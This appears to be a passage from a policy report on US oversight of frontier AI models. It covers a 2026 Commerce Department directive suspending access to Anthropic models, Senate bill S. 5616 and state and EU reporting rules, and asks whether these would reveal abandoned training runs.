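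Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the letter relied on a 2018 export-control statute and on a regulation about military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Commerce had apparently never before treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as a controlled technology. Its advisory opinions had held that remote access to cloud software was not an export. One of Anthropic's customers sued, arguing in part that the directive exceeded the government's authority.

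Officials knew about Fable well before they ordered access suspended. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it had worked with the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private organizations for thousands of hours to test the model's safeguards before launch. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman wrote for Reuters that the order came after Amazon researchers reported a way to bypass those safeguards. Anthropic replied that the flaws this exposed were minor and that other public models could find them too.

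The episode shows that Commerce can act against a model very quickly without a standing reporting duty, if it knows the model exists. It is weaker evidence that quarterly reports would have prevented the dispute. Officials had already helped test Fable, and Anthropic's own test results would probably not have included a bypass its testers had missed. Reports would have been more useful for models that no outsider had tried. A shelved model has no customers to discover its flaws and alert the government, so without a report Commerce may never learn that it exists.

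On 26 June, Commerce exempted a group of trusted partners from the license requirement for Mythos 5, and it lifted the remaining restrictions four days later. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, and to report malicious activity. He reserved the right to reimpose the license requirement if Anthropic broke its commitments. Anthropic also promised to let federal authorities test its frontier models before release, as Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

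These promises are firmer than ordinary voluntary ones because Lutnick backed them with a threat. But they bind only Anthropic, and its promise of early access concerns models it plans to release. Whether Anthropic would have to disclose an abandoned run depends on what the protocols for future models require.

Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* warns that without broader safety rules, Commerce may have no option except one-off private directives. Anthropic and OpenAI also disliked this approach and pressed the administration to codify a process for reviewing new models, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Anthropic wanted the government to be able to block unsafe deployments under a process set by statute. Such a process would make release decisions more predictable, but it would not reveal models that companies had decided not to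 deploy.

### Bills in Congress

Republican Mitt Romney and four other senators introduced S. 5616, the U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024), on 19 December 2024. The bill would have created an office in the Commerce Department to oversee models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as in the executive order. The office could have prohibited a company from deploying a model if the company had not done enough to reduce the model's chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber risks.

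The bill's definitions conflict on when oversight should begin. It defines a developer to include anyone "taking steps to initiate a training run" of a covered model, which suggests that the drafters meant to cover training. But a model is covered only if it "is accessible to users in the United States". Read literally, this excludes a half-trained model and a finished one that is never released. A broader reading would include models that a company intends to make accessible, which would cover many planned runs but not a model built only for internal use.

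The bill's evaluation provisions concern deployment, which it defines as providing access to a model outside its developer's custody. A company seeking to deploy a covered model would have had to evaluate it and send the office the results. After accepting the company's written notice, the office could have taken up to 90 days to review the model. If the company had withdrawn the model during the review, the office would still have had the test results. The office would also have had to give Congress annual statistics on the number and outcomes of its reviews, which might have reflected some late withdrawals. BIS's 2024 draft did not provide for such statistics.

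S. 5616 also called for red-teaming standards that applied during training and for procedures for reporting large data centers, but not for reporting what happened to the training runs inside them. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

The Congressional Research Service (CRS) mentions two later proposals. The Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025, H.R. 6356, would require evaluations of certain models before deployment. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026, a discussion draft, would outline transparency and assessment frameworks and security testing for frontier models. CRS does not mention any requirement in the draft to give notice when a company starts or stops a run, but its description is too brief to rule one out. CRS also says Congress could consider whether to keep relying on voluntary engagement or require testing before release,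 but neither option would necessarily cover abandoned runs.

H.R. 6356 will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current term ends in January 2027. The next Congress could start from the September accord, which suggests that "it may make sense to codify these steps" over time. But if Congress made only the accord's audits and board reviews compulsory, the government would not necessarily see the findings. To learn about abandoned runs, the government would need a law requiring companies to report planned training, as section 4.2 did, and then when and why a run ended.

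### State and European duties

California, New York and the European Union have their own rules, which apply in different circumstances. California's 2025 frontier AI law requires large developers to send state officials summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using frontier models internally, so it could cover a shelved model that staff still use. New York's RAISE Act requires large developers to report safety incidents. The EU's rules apply only if the developer plans to put the model on the market.
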